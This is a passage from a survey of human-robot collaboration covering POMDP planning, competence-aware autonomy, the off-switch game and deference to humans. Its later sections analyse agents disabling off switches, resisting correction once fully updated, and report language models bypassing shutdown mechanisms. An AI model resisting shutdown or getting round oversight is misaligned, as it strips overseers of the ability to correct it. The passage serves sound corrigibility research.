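People seldom describe the world in the terms a robot's state uses. They say that something is "near the pond", and a planner has to turn that into probabilities. Burks, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning*, did this for a game in which one robot, the cop, hunts another, the robber, through the rooms of a mock home. A person watched security cameras and told the cop what they saw. The probability that the person chooses description *i* when the robber is at location *s* is

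P(*i* | *s*) = exp(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *s* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ exp(*w*<sub>*j*</sub> · *s* + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>), summed over all descriptions *j*.

The weights *w* and *b* determine where one description becomes more likely than another. Halfway between "in front of the desk" and "left of the desk", the two descriptions are about equally likely. The cop can then update its belief by Bayes' rule, as it would with a camera report. Its planner chooses movements and questions together, so a single action might be to search the library and ask whether the robber is in the kitchen.

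The robber started each hunt in one of five places, three on one map and two on another. The cop took 202 seconds on average to catch the robber without help, 114 when the person only volunteered reports, 71 when the person only answered questions, and 50 when the person did both. These results come from one participant, and the cop's planner assumed it would get answers, so they demonstrate the method more than they measure how much it helps.

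*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) removed that system's need for a full map with every landmark named in advance. In its simulation, a drone searches one square kilometer for a target that moves quickly by road or slowly on foot. The person can draw an outline on the map at any time and label it, for example "Farm". The software simplifies the outline to a polygon and builds a model like the one above for terms such as "near" and "north of". The person can then use the new landmark in reports, and the drone can use it in questions such as "Is the target north of the farm?" The drone receives a reward of 100 for catching the target and loses 1 for each question.

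Each sketch changes the planning problem, so a policy computed in advance would be out of date. The drone therefore plans with POMCP, the sampling planner that needs only a simulator, and each new plan uses the latest version of the simulator. The hidden state also includes whether the target is on the road or on foot, and the drone can ask about this too. It models the person with two fixed numbers, the probability that they answer and the probability that an answer is right.

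In a study with 36 people, each person helped the drone in three searches of up to 15 minutes.

| Help from the person | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 |
| Answers to the drone's questions | 28 of 36 |
| Volunteered reports | 32 of 36 |
| Both | 35 of 36 |

All three kinds of help gave significantly better results than no help. The middle two rows are in the opposite order from those in the cop's game, though a difference of four searches could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that people answered only 57% of the drone's questions, and some said they had trouble noticing when it had asked one. People whose reports were more accurate also tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation. How often people answered was not clearly related to their results.

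### Rules that correct the world model

A report like "the target is north of the farm" helps a robot only if its model can represent that information. The delivery robot's model can't represent a bridge that is closed only to wheeled vehicles, but the dispatcher can still give it a rule that the model can represent, such as "don't use the bridge today".

*Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) tested whether people can supply such rules. In the study, 24 participants did six tasks in which a team of drones had to photograph targets and visit or supply friendly sites. For each task, participants saw a plan from an automated planner and then an update that the planner could not represent. In one task, the update was fog over two squares of the map, where photographs would probably fail, and participants had to say what the drones should do about it.

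The participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers translated them by hand into linear temporal logic, a notation for describing properties of a whole sequence of states with terms such as "always", "at some point" and "not until". For example, "UAV1 to take all photos" becomes, for every target, "at some point UAV1 has a photo of it". The planner then looked for a new plan that met its original goals and as many of these preferences as it could, without anyone having to change its model of what actions do.

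Singh and colleagues scored the plans with a separate model that did include the new information. This model gave points for each goal and preference a plan met and subtracted one point for each action.

| Task | Original plan | With people's rules | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the map | 72 | 80.9 | 83 |
| A hostile target with missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 |
| A drone slowed by headwind | 76 | 85.8 | 92 |
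| A drone out of service | 63 | 67.3 | 68 |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 |
| Uncertain location of supplies | 70 | 76.9 | 80 |

The rules raised the expected return by 10.2% on average and left it 8.2% below the optimum. People recovered about half of the planner's total loss across the six tasks. They recovered the least in the missile and low-fuel tasks, at 26% and 34%. Both tasks involved weighing the risk of losing a drone, and the participants did not know the scoring model's rewards. Only nine of the 144 sets of rules failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the update.

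Some participants gave step-by-step commands, but most rules described a result and left the method to the planner. This helped in the fog task, where many people's own plans sent a drone to photograph the target from one side of the fog, but their rule said only to avoid taking photographs in the fog. The planner followed the rule and found a shorter route. In the missile task, the rules did not constrain the drones as people had intended, and the plans people had drawn up by hand scored three points more than the planner's. Letting people see the new plan and revise their rules might have fixed this, but the study did not try it.

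The study told participants what the planner was missing, so it doesn't show that they would have noticed it themselves. Translating each participant's six tasks by hand also took about half an hour. Another problem is that a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. If "don't use the bridge" saves the delivery robot from a certain −100 today but still applies after the bridge reopens to wheeled traffic, the robot will lose 20 on every later trip for which its original figures of 60 and 40 hold.

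### Learning how much autonomy an action merits

A person who has watched the robot may predict better than its simulator whether it can climb the ramp. The system in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses this knowledge without asking for a probability. It chooses an action and a level of autonomy together, and learns from how people respond.

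At level 0, the person carries out the action. At level 1, the robot asks first, and the person approves or disapproves. At level 2, the robot acts while the person watches and can override it. At level 3, the robot acts with nobody involved. The robot keeps an estimate of how likely each feedback signal is in each situation (approval or disapproval at level 1, an override or no signal at level 2) and uses it to plan. Disapproval, for instance, leaves the robot where it was, while an override leaves it wherever the person takes it.

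The system minimizes the total cost of reaching its goal. In the simplest version, the cost of taking action *a* at level *l* in state *s* is a weighted sum:

*w*<sub>1</sub> *C*(*s*, *a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub> *μ*(*s*, *a*, *l*) + *w*<sub>3</sub> *ρ*(*s*, *a*, *l*),

where *C* is the cost of the action itself, *μ* is the cost of operating at that level, and *ρ* is the cost to the person. The last two can also depend on the level the robot was using just before.

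Suppose the delivery robot is at the foot of the ramp and knows that the bridge is open. As before, it gets up a dry ramp 95% of the time and a wet one 35% of the time, and it rains on a quarter of days. Having someone carry it up costs 30. Asking for approval costs 5, and the person approves if the ramp is dry and carries the robot if the ramp is wet. Supervision costs 12, plus 30 if the wheels slip and the person has to carry the robot.

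| Level | Dry ramp | Wet ramp | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: person carries the robot | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1: robot asks for approval | 85 | 65 | 80 |
| 2: person supervises | 86.5 | 68.5 | 82 |
| 3: robot climbs alone | 90 | −30 | 60 |

A robot that can't tell wet days from dry ones should ask for supervision every time, which gives an average of 82. If it can tell, it should climb the ramp alone on dry days and ask someone to carry it on wet days, which raises the average to 85. It then needs a person only on the quarter of days that are wet.

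The robot has to try a level of autonomy to learn how people respond to it, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore make it ask permission before it first uses a level that its current rules forbid, and it tends to try neighboring levels that seem to have higher expected utility. They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the level with the highest expected utility for every action, provided that people respond consistently, every situation keeps recurring, and people allow each level on the way to the best one.

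A delivery robot on a simulated campus had to deal with road crossings and with doors whose colors meant different things in different buildings. When it repeated the same delivery, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, it did 88% of its actions alone and handed over the rest. This took about 275 feedback signals, mostly early on, compared with about 375 when the deliveries varied. No real people took part, and the simulated supervisor was designed to be consistent.

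Consistent responses can nevertheless look random to the robot. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a person who lets a robot open light doors but not heavy ones. The robot's model leaves out weight, so it only learns that it may open a closed door half the time. In their method, the robot looks for situations it has met at least 30 times where it still can't predict the person's response. It checks which unused sensor features correlate with the responses, and adds the best one to its model if that improves predictions on data set aside for testing. In a simulated campus with varied deliveries, this robot reached the optimal level of autonomy in nearly all states, while an otherwise identical robot with a fixed set of features barely improved. The method can only add features that the robot's sensors already record. It also needs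 varied tasks. A robot that always made the same delivery used only one crossing and never discovered that visibility mattered there.

These systems learn how people respond to the robot, which is related to its capability but not the same. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor who understands the robot poorly can keep it at too low a level of autonomy. Overrating the robot is more dangerous. If the supervisor overestimates its grip and approves every wet climb, the approvals will count in favor of more autonomy. The robot therefore also needs its own record of successful and failed climbs.

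### Comparing a question with acting alone

An operator may also know facts that affect a whole plan, such as how often a robot slips on a certain path or how much a certain delivery matters. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, work out which of these facts is worth asking for. Their agent sees its state but is unsure of the transition probabilities or the rewards. Let π be its best policy under its current belief, *b*<sub>*y*</sub> its belief after answer *y*, and π<sub>*y*</sub> the best policy under that new belief. The gain from the answer is

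Gain(*y*) = *V*(π<sub>*y*</sub>, *b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(π, *b*<sub>*y*</sub>),

where *V*(π, *b*) is the long-run expected utility of following policy π under belief *b*. Averaged over the possible answers, this gain is the value of information, here applied to whole policies. The agent then uses the net-value rule to choose between asking and acting alone.

Both terms use the new belief, because bad news can be useful. Suppose the delivery robot has no camera and the dispatcher says "closed". Under the robot's new belief of 0.174, its old plan is worth −65.2 and the long route is worth 40, so the answer has gained it 105.2. Comparing the 40 with the 60 it expected before asking would wrongly show a loss of 20.

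The method is called myopic because it assumes that the agent will ask one question now and never change its policy again. It is optimal when that assumption holds. Cohn and colleagues tested it on two tiny problems, a tree of seven states and a grid of nine. In the grid, the agent could ask about the effect of one action in one state, and it chose a state on the best path to the goal, next to a large penalty. The answer was worth 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question and 0.740 for the best single question in hindsight. When the agent could ask twice, choosing each question with this method did about as well as the best fixed pair of questions.

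The agent sometimes did better by waiting to ask than by asking at the start. Cohn and colleagues added a rule that the agent postpones its question if every possible answer would lead to the same next action. For questions about the effects of actions, the rule raised the value in the grid from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent first found out which part of the grid it had ended up in. The rule made no difference for questions about rewards.

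The agent can overestimate a question's value if it will soon learn more anyway. In the tree, it predicted a gain of 0.021, but the real gain was 0.012 when two other facts arrived unexpectedly after the answer. It also treats the operator as always right, even when its own experience suggests otherwise. For the delivery robot, this assumption would raise the apparent value of asking after a "closed" report from 12.7 to 18.5. If a question cost 15, the robot would ask when it shouldn't.

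### Helpers who are absent or wrong

The CoBots are mobile robots that Manuela Veloso and her colleagues developed to provide services in multi-floor buildings. Basich and colleagues describe how the robots actively seek outside help to overcome their limitations, so they depend on whoever is there to give it. Burks and colleagues trace how planning models from the same line of research came to account for this dependence. The oracular POMDP, which Armstrong-Crews and Veloso introduced in 2007, added the option of asking a question to the QMDP approximation, which otherwise gives an agent no reason to seek information. It assumed that the person always answers correctly and that asking carries a fixed penalty. In 2011, Stephanie Rosenthal and Veloso published the HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), a version for helpers who are not always available. A companion method with Anind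 Dey estimates how often helpers answer and how often they are right. In these models, the robot could ask only where it was.

A helper's availability matters as much as accuracy if asking takes up time whether or not anyone replies. When the dispatcher is right 95% of the time, the delivery robot should ask after a "closed" report only if the chance of a reply is above 79%. If the dispatcher replied only 57% of the time, as the drone's human partners did, the expected benefit of asking would be 7.2, less than the 10 lost to the time spent asking.

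These models usually treat a missing answer as no evidence, which is a mistake if helpers are busiest when something has gone wrong. Suppose the dispatcher replies on 90% of days when the bridge is open but only 50% of days when it is closed, because closures bring many more calls. Silence alone should then lower the robot's belief that the bridge is open from 0.8 to 0.44, and the robot should go round.

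Burks and colleagues also varied the accuracy and availability of simulated helpers, along with the drone's estimates of both. The true values mattered more than the estimates, although the drone did slightly better when it underrated a helper's accuracy than when it overrated it. They ran only 50 searches per combination, too few to detect small effects. Asmar and Kochenderfer found a much larger penalty for trusting poor advisers, so a rough guess about a helper's accuracy may not always be good enough.

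### How badly designed help shows

Asking people questions constantly lowers an agent's utility even when every answer is as good as promised. The delivery robot averages a utility of 80.4 per trip with its camera alone. If it also asks the dispatcher after every "closed" report, it averages 81.1 after subtracting the penalty for each question. If it asks on every trip, it averages only 74.2, because nearly three-quarters of its questions follow an "open" report and add just 0.7 each before the penalty.

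A designer can find useless or premature questions by replanning with each possible answer. If the plan is the same every time, the question was useless, and if only the later steps differ, it may have come too early. Agents that ask whenever they are unsure are prone to asking useless questions. For example, Cohn and colleagues describe a state where every action leads to the same place. An agent that has learned only which action to take, and how confident to be in each choice, may ask for help there even though any action would do.

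An agent should also ask fewer questions as it learns. In the simulations of Basich and colleagues, the robot with a fixed set of features kept needing feedback at the same rate, and its deliveries kept yielding less utility than it predicted. Together, these results suggest that the robot can't represent the reason for people's answers, so more answers won't help.

The helper's behavior can also reveal design faults. In the drone study, several people were frustrated that the drone seemed to ignore their reports, although it was sometimes flying to cut off the target's escape. One person knowingly gave a false report to draw the drone away from a town it kept returning to. The system accepted only reports about the target, so the person could not honestly give an order, although the report "the target is not in the town" would have worked as well.

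People can also supply more information than the planner can use. Each sketch gave the drone more questions to consider in the same planning time. Simulated helpers did best when they drew about one sketch per minute. Real participants showed no clear overall trend, but three of the four searches with the most sketches failed. In those three, the drone kept repeating the same routes.

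## Deciding when to leave the decision to a person

A robot can ask people for facts and then decide for itself, or it can hand the decision over to them. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a customer's house and nobody is in. It could leave the parcel with a neighbor, which the customer would value at 60 if they trust the neighbor and at −50 if they don't. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the customer trusts the neighbor. It could take the parcel back to the depot, which is worth 0. Or it could message the customer, propose leaving the parcel with the neighbor, and do whatever the customer decides.

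### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyzed this kind of choice to find out when a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. The robot wants to maximize *U*, the value of an action to a person, but is unsure what *U* is. It moves first, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Robot's choice | If the person would approve | If the person would refuse |
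|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting without asking includes anything that bypasses the person, such as disabling the off switch. In the parcel example, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (−50) = 16. Switching off, or going back to the depot, is worth 0. If the customer never makes a mistake, deferring is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36, because the customer stops the robot whenever the action would do harm.

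Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general result for a rational person, meaning one who approves the action unless its value is negative. Deferring is then never worse than the robot's best choice on its own, and its advantage is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

The advantage of leaving the decision to the person is the smaller of two quantities, the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. Here they are 36 and 20, so the advantage is 20. It is positive whenever the robot thinks both cases are possible, and is still 2.5 when the robot is 95% confident that the action is good. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free observation.

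This works only if the person's decision depends on *U*. If a fault cut the robot's power at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 8, half as much as acting. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself against random power cuts but not against a rational person with an off switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the customer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not they trust the neighbor. Deferring is then worth 36(1 − *e*) − 20*e* = 36 − 56*e*. This is more than 16 only when *e* is below 20/56, about 0.36. This limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence that the customer trusts the neighbor.

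| Robot's confidence | Best choice alone | Value of deferring | Highest *e* at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Return to depot, 0 | 24 − 54*e* | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | Leave parcel, 16 | 36 − 56*e* | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | Leave parcel, 38 | 48 − 58*e* | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | Leave parcel, 54.5 | 57 − 59.5*e* | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | Leave parcel, 58.9 | 59.4 − 59.9*e* | 0.008 |

A confident robot expects little benefit from a correct refusal and a large loss from a mistaken one. The table also assumes that sending the message does not lower utility. If it lowers utility by 10, as a question to the dispatcher did, the limit at a confidence of 0.6 falls to 0.18, and above a confidence of 0.8 the robot should not ask even a customer who is never wrong.

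Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational person, like the adviser in Asmar and Kochenderfer's model, who approves an action of value *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)).

The number β corresponds to 1/λ in the earlier model, so a larger β means a less reliable person. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring is the best choice if and only if

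σ² × E[π′(*U*)] > |μ| × P(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how strongly approval responds to value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand side is what the robot gains because the person's answers depend on the action's value. The right-hand side is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. In the parcel example, where the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 54, deferring stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 90. A person with that β would approve an action worth −50 about 36% of the time.

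Sometimes the person is clearly a worse judge than the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

A designer can make the robot more willing to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this lowers the robot's performance. In a version of the game where the robot also received a noisy signal of the customer's preferences, its average utility was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The more actions it had to choose from, the more utility it lost for a given increase in its willingness to defer.

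### Expecting to learn

Uncertainty about a person's values does not by itself make an agent defer. A robot that is 60% sure about the neighbor should still act alone if the customer's answers are no better than coin tosses. michaelcohen (2023) points out in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will maximize the average of the utility functions it considers possible, however many there are. He suggests that designers should look at expected information gain rather than utility uncertainty.

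Defenders of the off-switch game can accept this point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average, because it cannot learn more about the reward. With an off switch, the agent can learn about the reward from the person's decision. A more serious difficulty is that the agent expects to learn less from that decision as its knowledge grows.

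### Fully updated deference

An agent may eventually learn everything it can from people, and then it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It follows from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own proof that a robot certain of a person's values should defer only if the person never errs.

The agent can also anticipate this point and avoid deferring before reaching it. If the customer is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 30.4. But if the robot could find out for certain whether the customer trusts the neighbor by reading their old messages, doing that and then deciding alone would be worth 36. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model. With other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and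 then decide.

This does not harm the customer if the robot's conclusions are right. Suppose, however, that the customer trusts the neighbor but does not want them to see that the parcel contains medicine, so leaving it with them is really worth −50. The robot's model covers trust but not privacy. It correctly learns that the customer trusts the neighbor and becomes certain that the action is worth 60. If the customer then refuses, the robot can explain the refusal only as a mistake.

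*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is sure people want paperclips but unsure which color they like. When they try to shut it down, it finds out their favorite color and carries on. The article includes an exchange about the problem between Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

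Russell replied that the paperclip case requires the agent's prior to give zero probability to everything people really want. An agent with a broad prior would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. If its prior left out the true utility function but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, which is probably far more than they could get on their own.

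Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more information is no longer worth what it takes to get it, which can happen well before the agent is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on values far from human ones. If the rule had a line missing, the resulting agent would not let anyone add it. The article concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a model of what people value that is wrong and can't be corrected.

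Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's post, does not find fully updated deference very compelling as an objection. He is more concerned that it is hard to write a prior that is sure to include the true utility function, and hard to specify correctly what people's behavior reveals about that function. If designers solved both problems, he thinks the agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would resist shutdown but would also do what people want.

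Uncertainty about values lets an agent correct mistakes that its prior allows for, but it gives no protection when the prior leaves out the truth or the agent misreads the evidence. People would most need a working off switch in those cases.

### Answers the agent does not trust

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent that is still uncertain may not defer. The first is that the agent may not value learning, because real agents may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is intractable in general, so real agents will only approximate it, and an agent that knows this should give some probability to updating wrongly. Even a very small probability of this makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Agents with other decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can also prefer not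 to learn.

Designers could avoid building agents with such rules. Neth grants that this is reasonable but points out that many people are wary of risk and unknown odds, and may want machines acting for them to decide with the same caution.

Neth's second reason is that the person's answer may not reveal their actual preferences. A noisy line might turn a "yes" into a "no", or the person might be lying or deceiving themselves. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that every value between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so booking has an expected value of 40. Deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If she gives a misleading answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. If Rob is less confident that booking is good, and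 thinks that every value between −40 and 60 is equally likely, he should defer as long as ε is below about 31%.

This example satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so hearing Alice's answer would never lower Rob's expected utility. But deferring also means obeying her answer. If ε is 2%, Rob would book whatever Alice said. Hearing her answer without having to obey it is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once, and deferring is worth slightly less. The delivery robot is in a similar position if its confidence is 0.95 and the customer errs 10% of the time. A refusal lowers its confidence only to 0.68, and leaving the parcel is then still worth about 25, so the robot would leave it despite the refusal.

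One reply is that the robot should ignore the refusal because it is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this for an agent with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's values exactly, and a prior over those values may be just as hard to get right. If the robot is overconfident for no good reason, the same calculation leads it to ignore a correct refusal.

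Defenders can add that an agent defers more readily when a mistake would be very harmful. If leaving the parcel with an untrusted neighbor were worth −5,000, a robot with a confidence of 0.99 should defer to anyone who errs less than about 46% of the time, rather than 0.8% when it is worth −50. This helps only if the robot recognizes how bad the outcome would be. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that wrongly believes people would hardly mind may carry out the plan without asking.

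Neth concludes that assumptions strong enough to guarantee deference may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions hold more widely but guarantee little. This is a good argument against claims that an agent will always defer. It has less force against designing an agent to defer when that is useful, because the condition for deferring to a person who errs already allows for misleading answers.

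### When the agent knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each side some private information. In its simplest example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff to both if the code runs. If it does not run, the payoff is 0.

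| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The average value of always asking is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields 1 on average. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, which is the best they can do without communicating. The assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational user half the time, although both want the same thing.

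Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can play optimally by always deferring if its observations add nothing to the user's, and that it never needs to defer if the user's observations add nothing to its own. Between these cases, the assistant doesn't always defer more when the user is better informed. In a variant of the game, the user's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code comes in two types.

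| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A immediately and ask only about type B, for an average of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for always asking. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, and can refuse only version 1.0, which avoids the payoff of −5.

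Letting the assistant send messages can also make it defer less. If it can report everything it has seen, it can always defer and still play optimally. But the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) constructs games with a limited set of messages in which adding one more takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

When both sides play optimally, more information and more messages never lower the payoff, even if they lead to less deference. Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can still be a problem because the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. They assume free feedback, a single round and a rational person, and they say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

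People may also fail to understand why a machine is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a damaged shelf. The robot's planned grasp is worth −840 to the operator if the shelf is damaged and 430 if it isn't. The operator can't see the damage and gives it a probability of 0.3, so the grasp has an expected value of 49 from her perspective. If she treats a question as routine, she will tell the robot to go ahead. The robot predicts this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking and carries out the harmful grasp.

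The failure disappears if she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she can then infer from the question that she should stop the robot. Tong also shows how repeated rounds can help, because the operator learns from the results of past actions and from the robot's questions.

### Deference as an estimate and as a rule

In all these models, the agent defers because it calculates that deferring has the highest expected utility. A designer can instead require the agent to obey a refusal or a shutdown command, whatever its estimates are.

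The case for relying on estimates is that people's judgement varies. An agent that estimates how often a person errs can treat an adult and a toddler differently, and can save people's time when they have little to add. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally. In the file-deletion game, always asking would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.

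A rule of always deferring can help because the agent's estimates may be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot is 95% confident about the neighbor and the customer errs 10% of the time. The rule lowers expected utility by about 3.5 if the robot's confidence is justified, but raises it by 14.4 if the true probability is only 0.6. The rule is therefore worth having if the robot is overconfident to this degree more than about 19% of the time. Some of the language models discussed earlier overestimated their own success by more than 35 percentage points, though on software tasks and not on what people want.

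A rule could require the robot to leave its off switch working and obey when someone uses it, or to ask only before actions that nobody can undo, rather than before every action. Such a rule interferes little with ordinary deliveries and protects people where overconfidence would do the most harm.

Building even this limited rule into an expected-utility agent is difficult. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* summarizes a result by Thornley. An agent that prefers that its shutdown button not be pressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers that it be pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

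Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between being shut down sooner or later. *The Veto Variable* notes that this would not require the agent to be uncertain about the objective.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no gain on the task, however large, can justify disobeying it. The agent values shutting down when the person says "shut down" and staying on when they don't, so it has no reason to press the button itself. Lexical priority violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a single ordinary utility function can't represent these preferences. Taken literally, it would also make the agent give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a million. A very large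 finite penalty for disobedience would avoid this, but a large enough gain on the task could then outweigh the penalty.

Training can also encourage deference through rewards. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and a person chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. The off-switch game is a special case of this game, but in the 2025 paper the AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned and does not depend on uncertainty about what the person wants.

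Telling a model to accept shutdown does not ensure that it will prefer to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled or bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

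## Testing whether human help improves the decisions

So far the dispatcher has helped the delivery robot only in calculations where every probability was known. On real trips, the designer has to measure whether help improves the robot's choices, and the result depends on what the designer compares those choices with.

### What to compare

Suppose again that the camera is right 90% of the time, the dispatcher is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and each question lowers utility by 10. A designer could test four arrangements.

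| Who chooses the route | Average utility before the cost of asking | After the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with its camera | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Dispatcher alone | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| Robot, asking after a "closed" report | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Robot that knows the state of the bridge | 88 | 88 |

The second row assumes that choosing a route takes as much of the dispatcher's time as answering a question.

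Comparing the robot only with and without help would show a gain of 3.3 before the cost of asking, but not that the dispatcher alone chooses slightly better routes than the two together. The advantage of combining them is that the dispatcher is needed on only 26% of trips. The last row shows the best result that any help could achieve. The robot alone falls 7.6 short of it, and asking questions recovers 3.3 of that. If a robot did badly even with all the facts, its planning would be at fault, and better questions would not fix that.

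These comparisons are needed even when the robot's stated uncertainty drops. Suppose the dispatcher only repeats what the camera shows, but the robot treats the answer as independent and asks on every trip. Its belief that the bridge is open rises from 0.973 to 0.999 after an "open" report and falls from 0.308 to 0.023 after a "closed" one. The robot becomes more certain but never changes its route, and its average falls from 80.4 to 70.4. A calibration check would reveal the error, because the bridge would be open on 31% of the days when the robot put the chance at 2.3%.

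Realized utility matters most, but it depends on luck as well as good judgement. Regret is the gap between the robot's result and the best possible result that day, so it removes some of the luck. For example, going round a closed bridge earns only 40 but involves no regret. The designer should also record the number of questions and the burden on the person, so that anyone who values the dispatcher's time differently can recalculate the total. Few studies are this thorough. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of results for patients.

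### Ask2Decide

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to ask for missing facts with the same agents given all the facts. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending candy. The agent gets a short request and incomplete or outdated records. An operator, either a person or a simulation, has the missing facts. The agent can ask questions, run an optimization solver and submit a plan, which it may revise up to twice if the operator rejects it. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

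A solver computes how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is optimal and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a fact is then

min over plans *x* of max { loss of *x* if the fact holds, loss of *x* if it does not }.

This is the most the agent can lose if it follows its safest plan without asking. For the delivery robot, the safest plan is the long route, which earns 40 instead of the 100 possible if the bridge is open, so the regret is 0.6. Unlike the value of information, regret does not depend on probabilities. If the bridge were 99% likely to be open, perfect information would be worth only 1.4, but the regret would still be 0.6. The benchmark therefore identifies facts that could change a plan, but an expected-utility agent may not find them all worth asking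 about.

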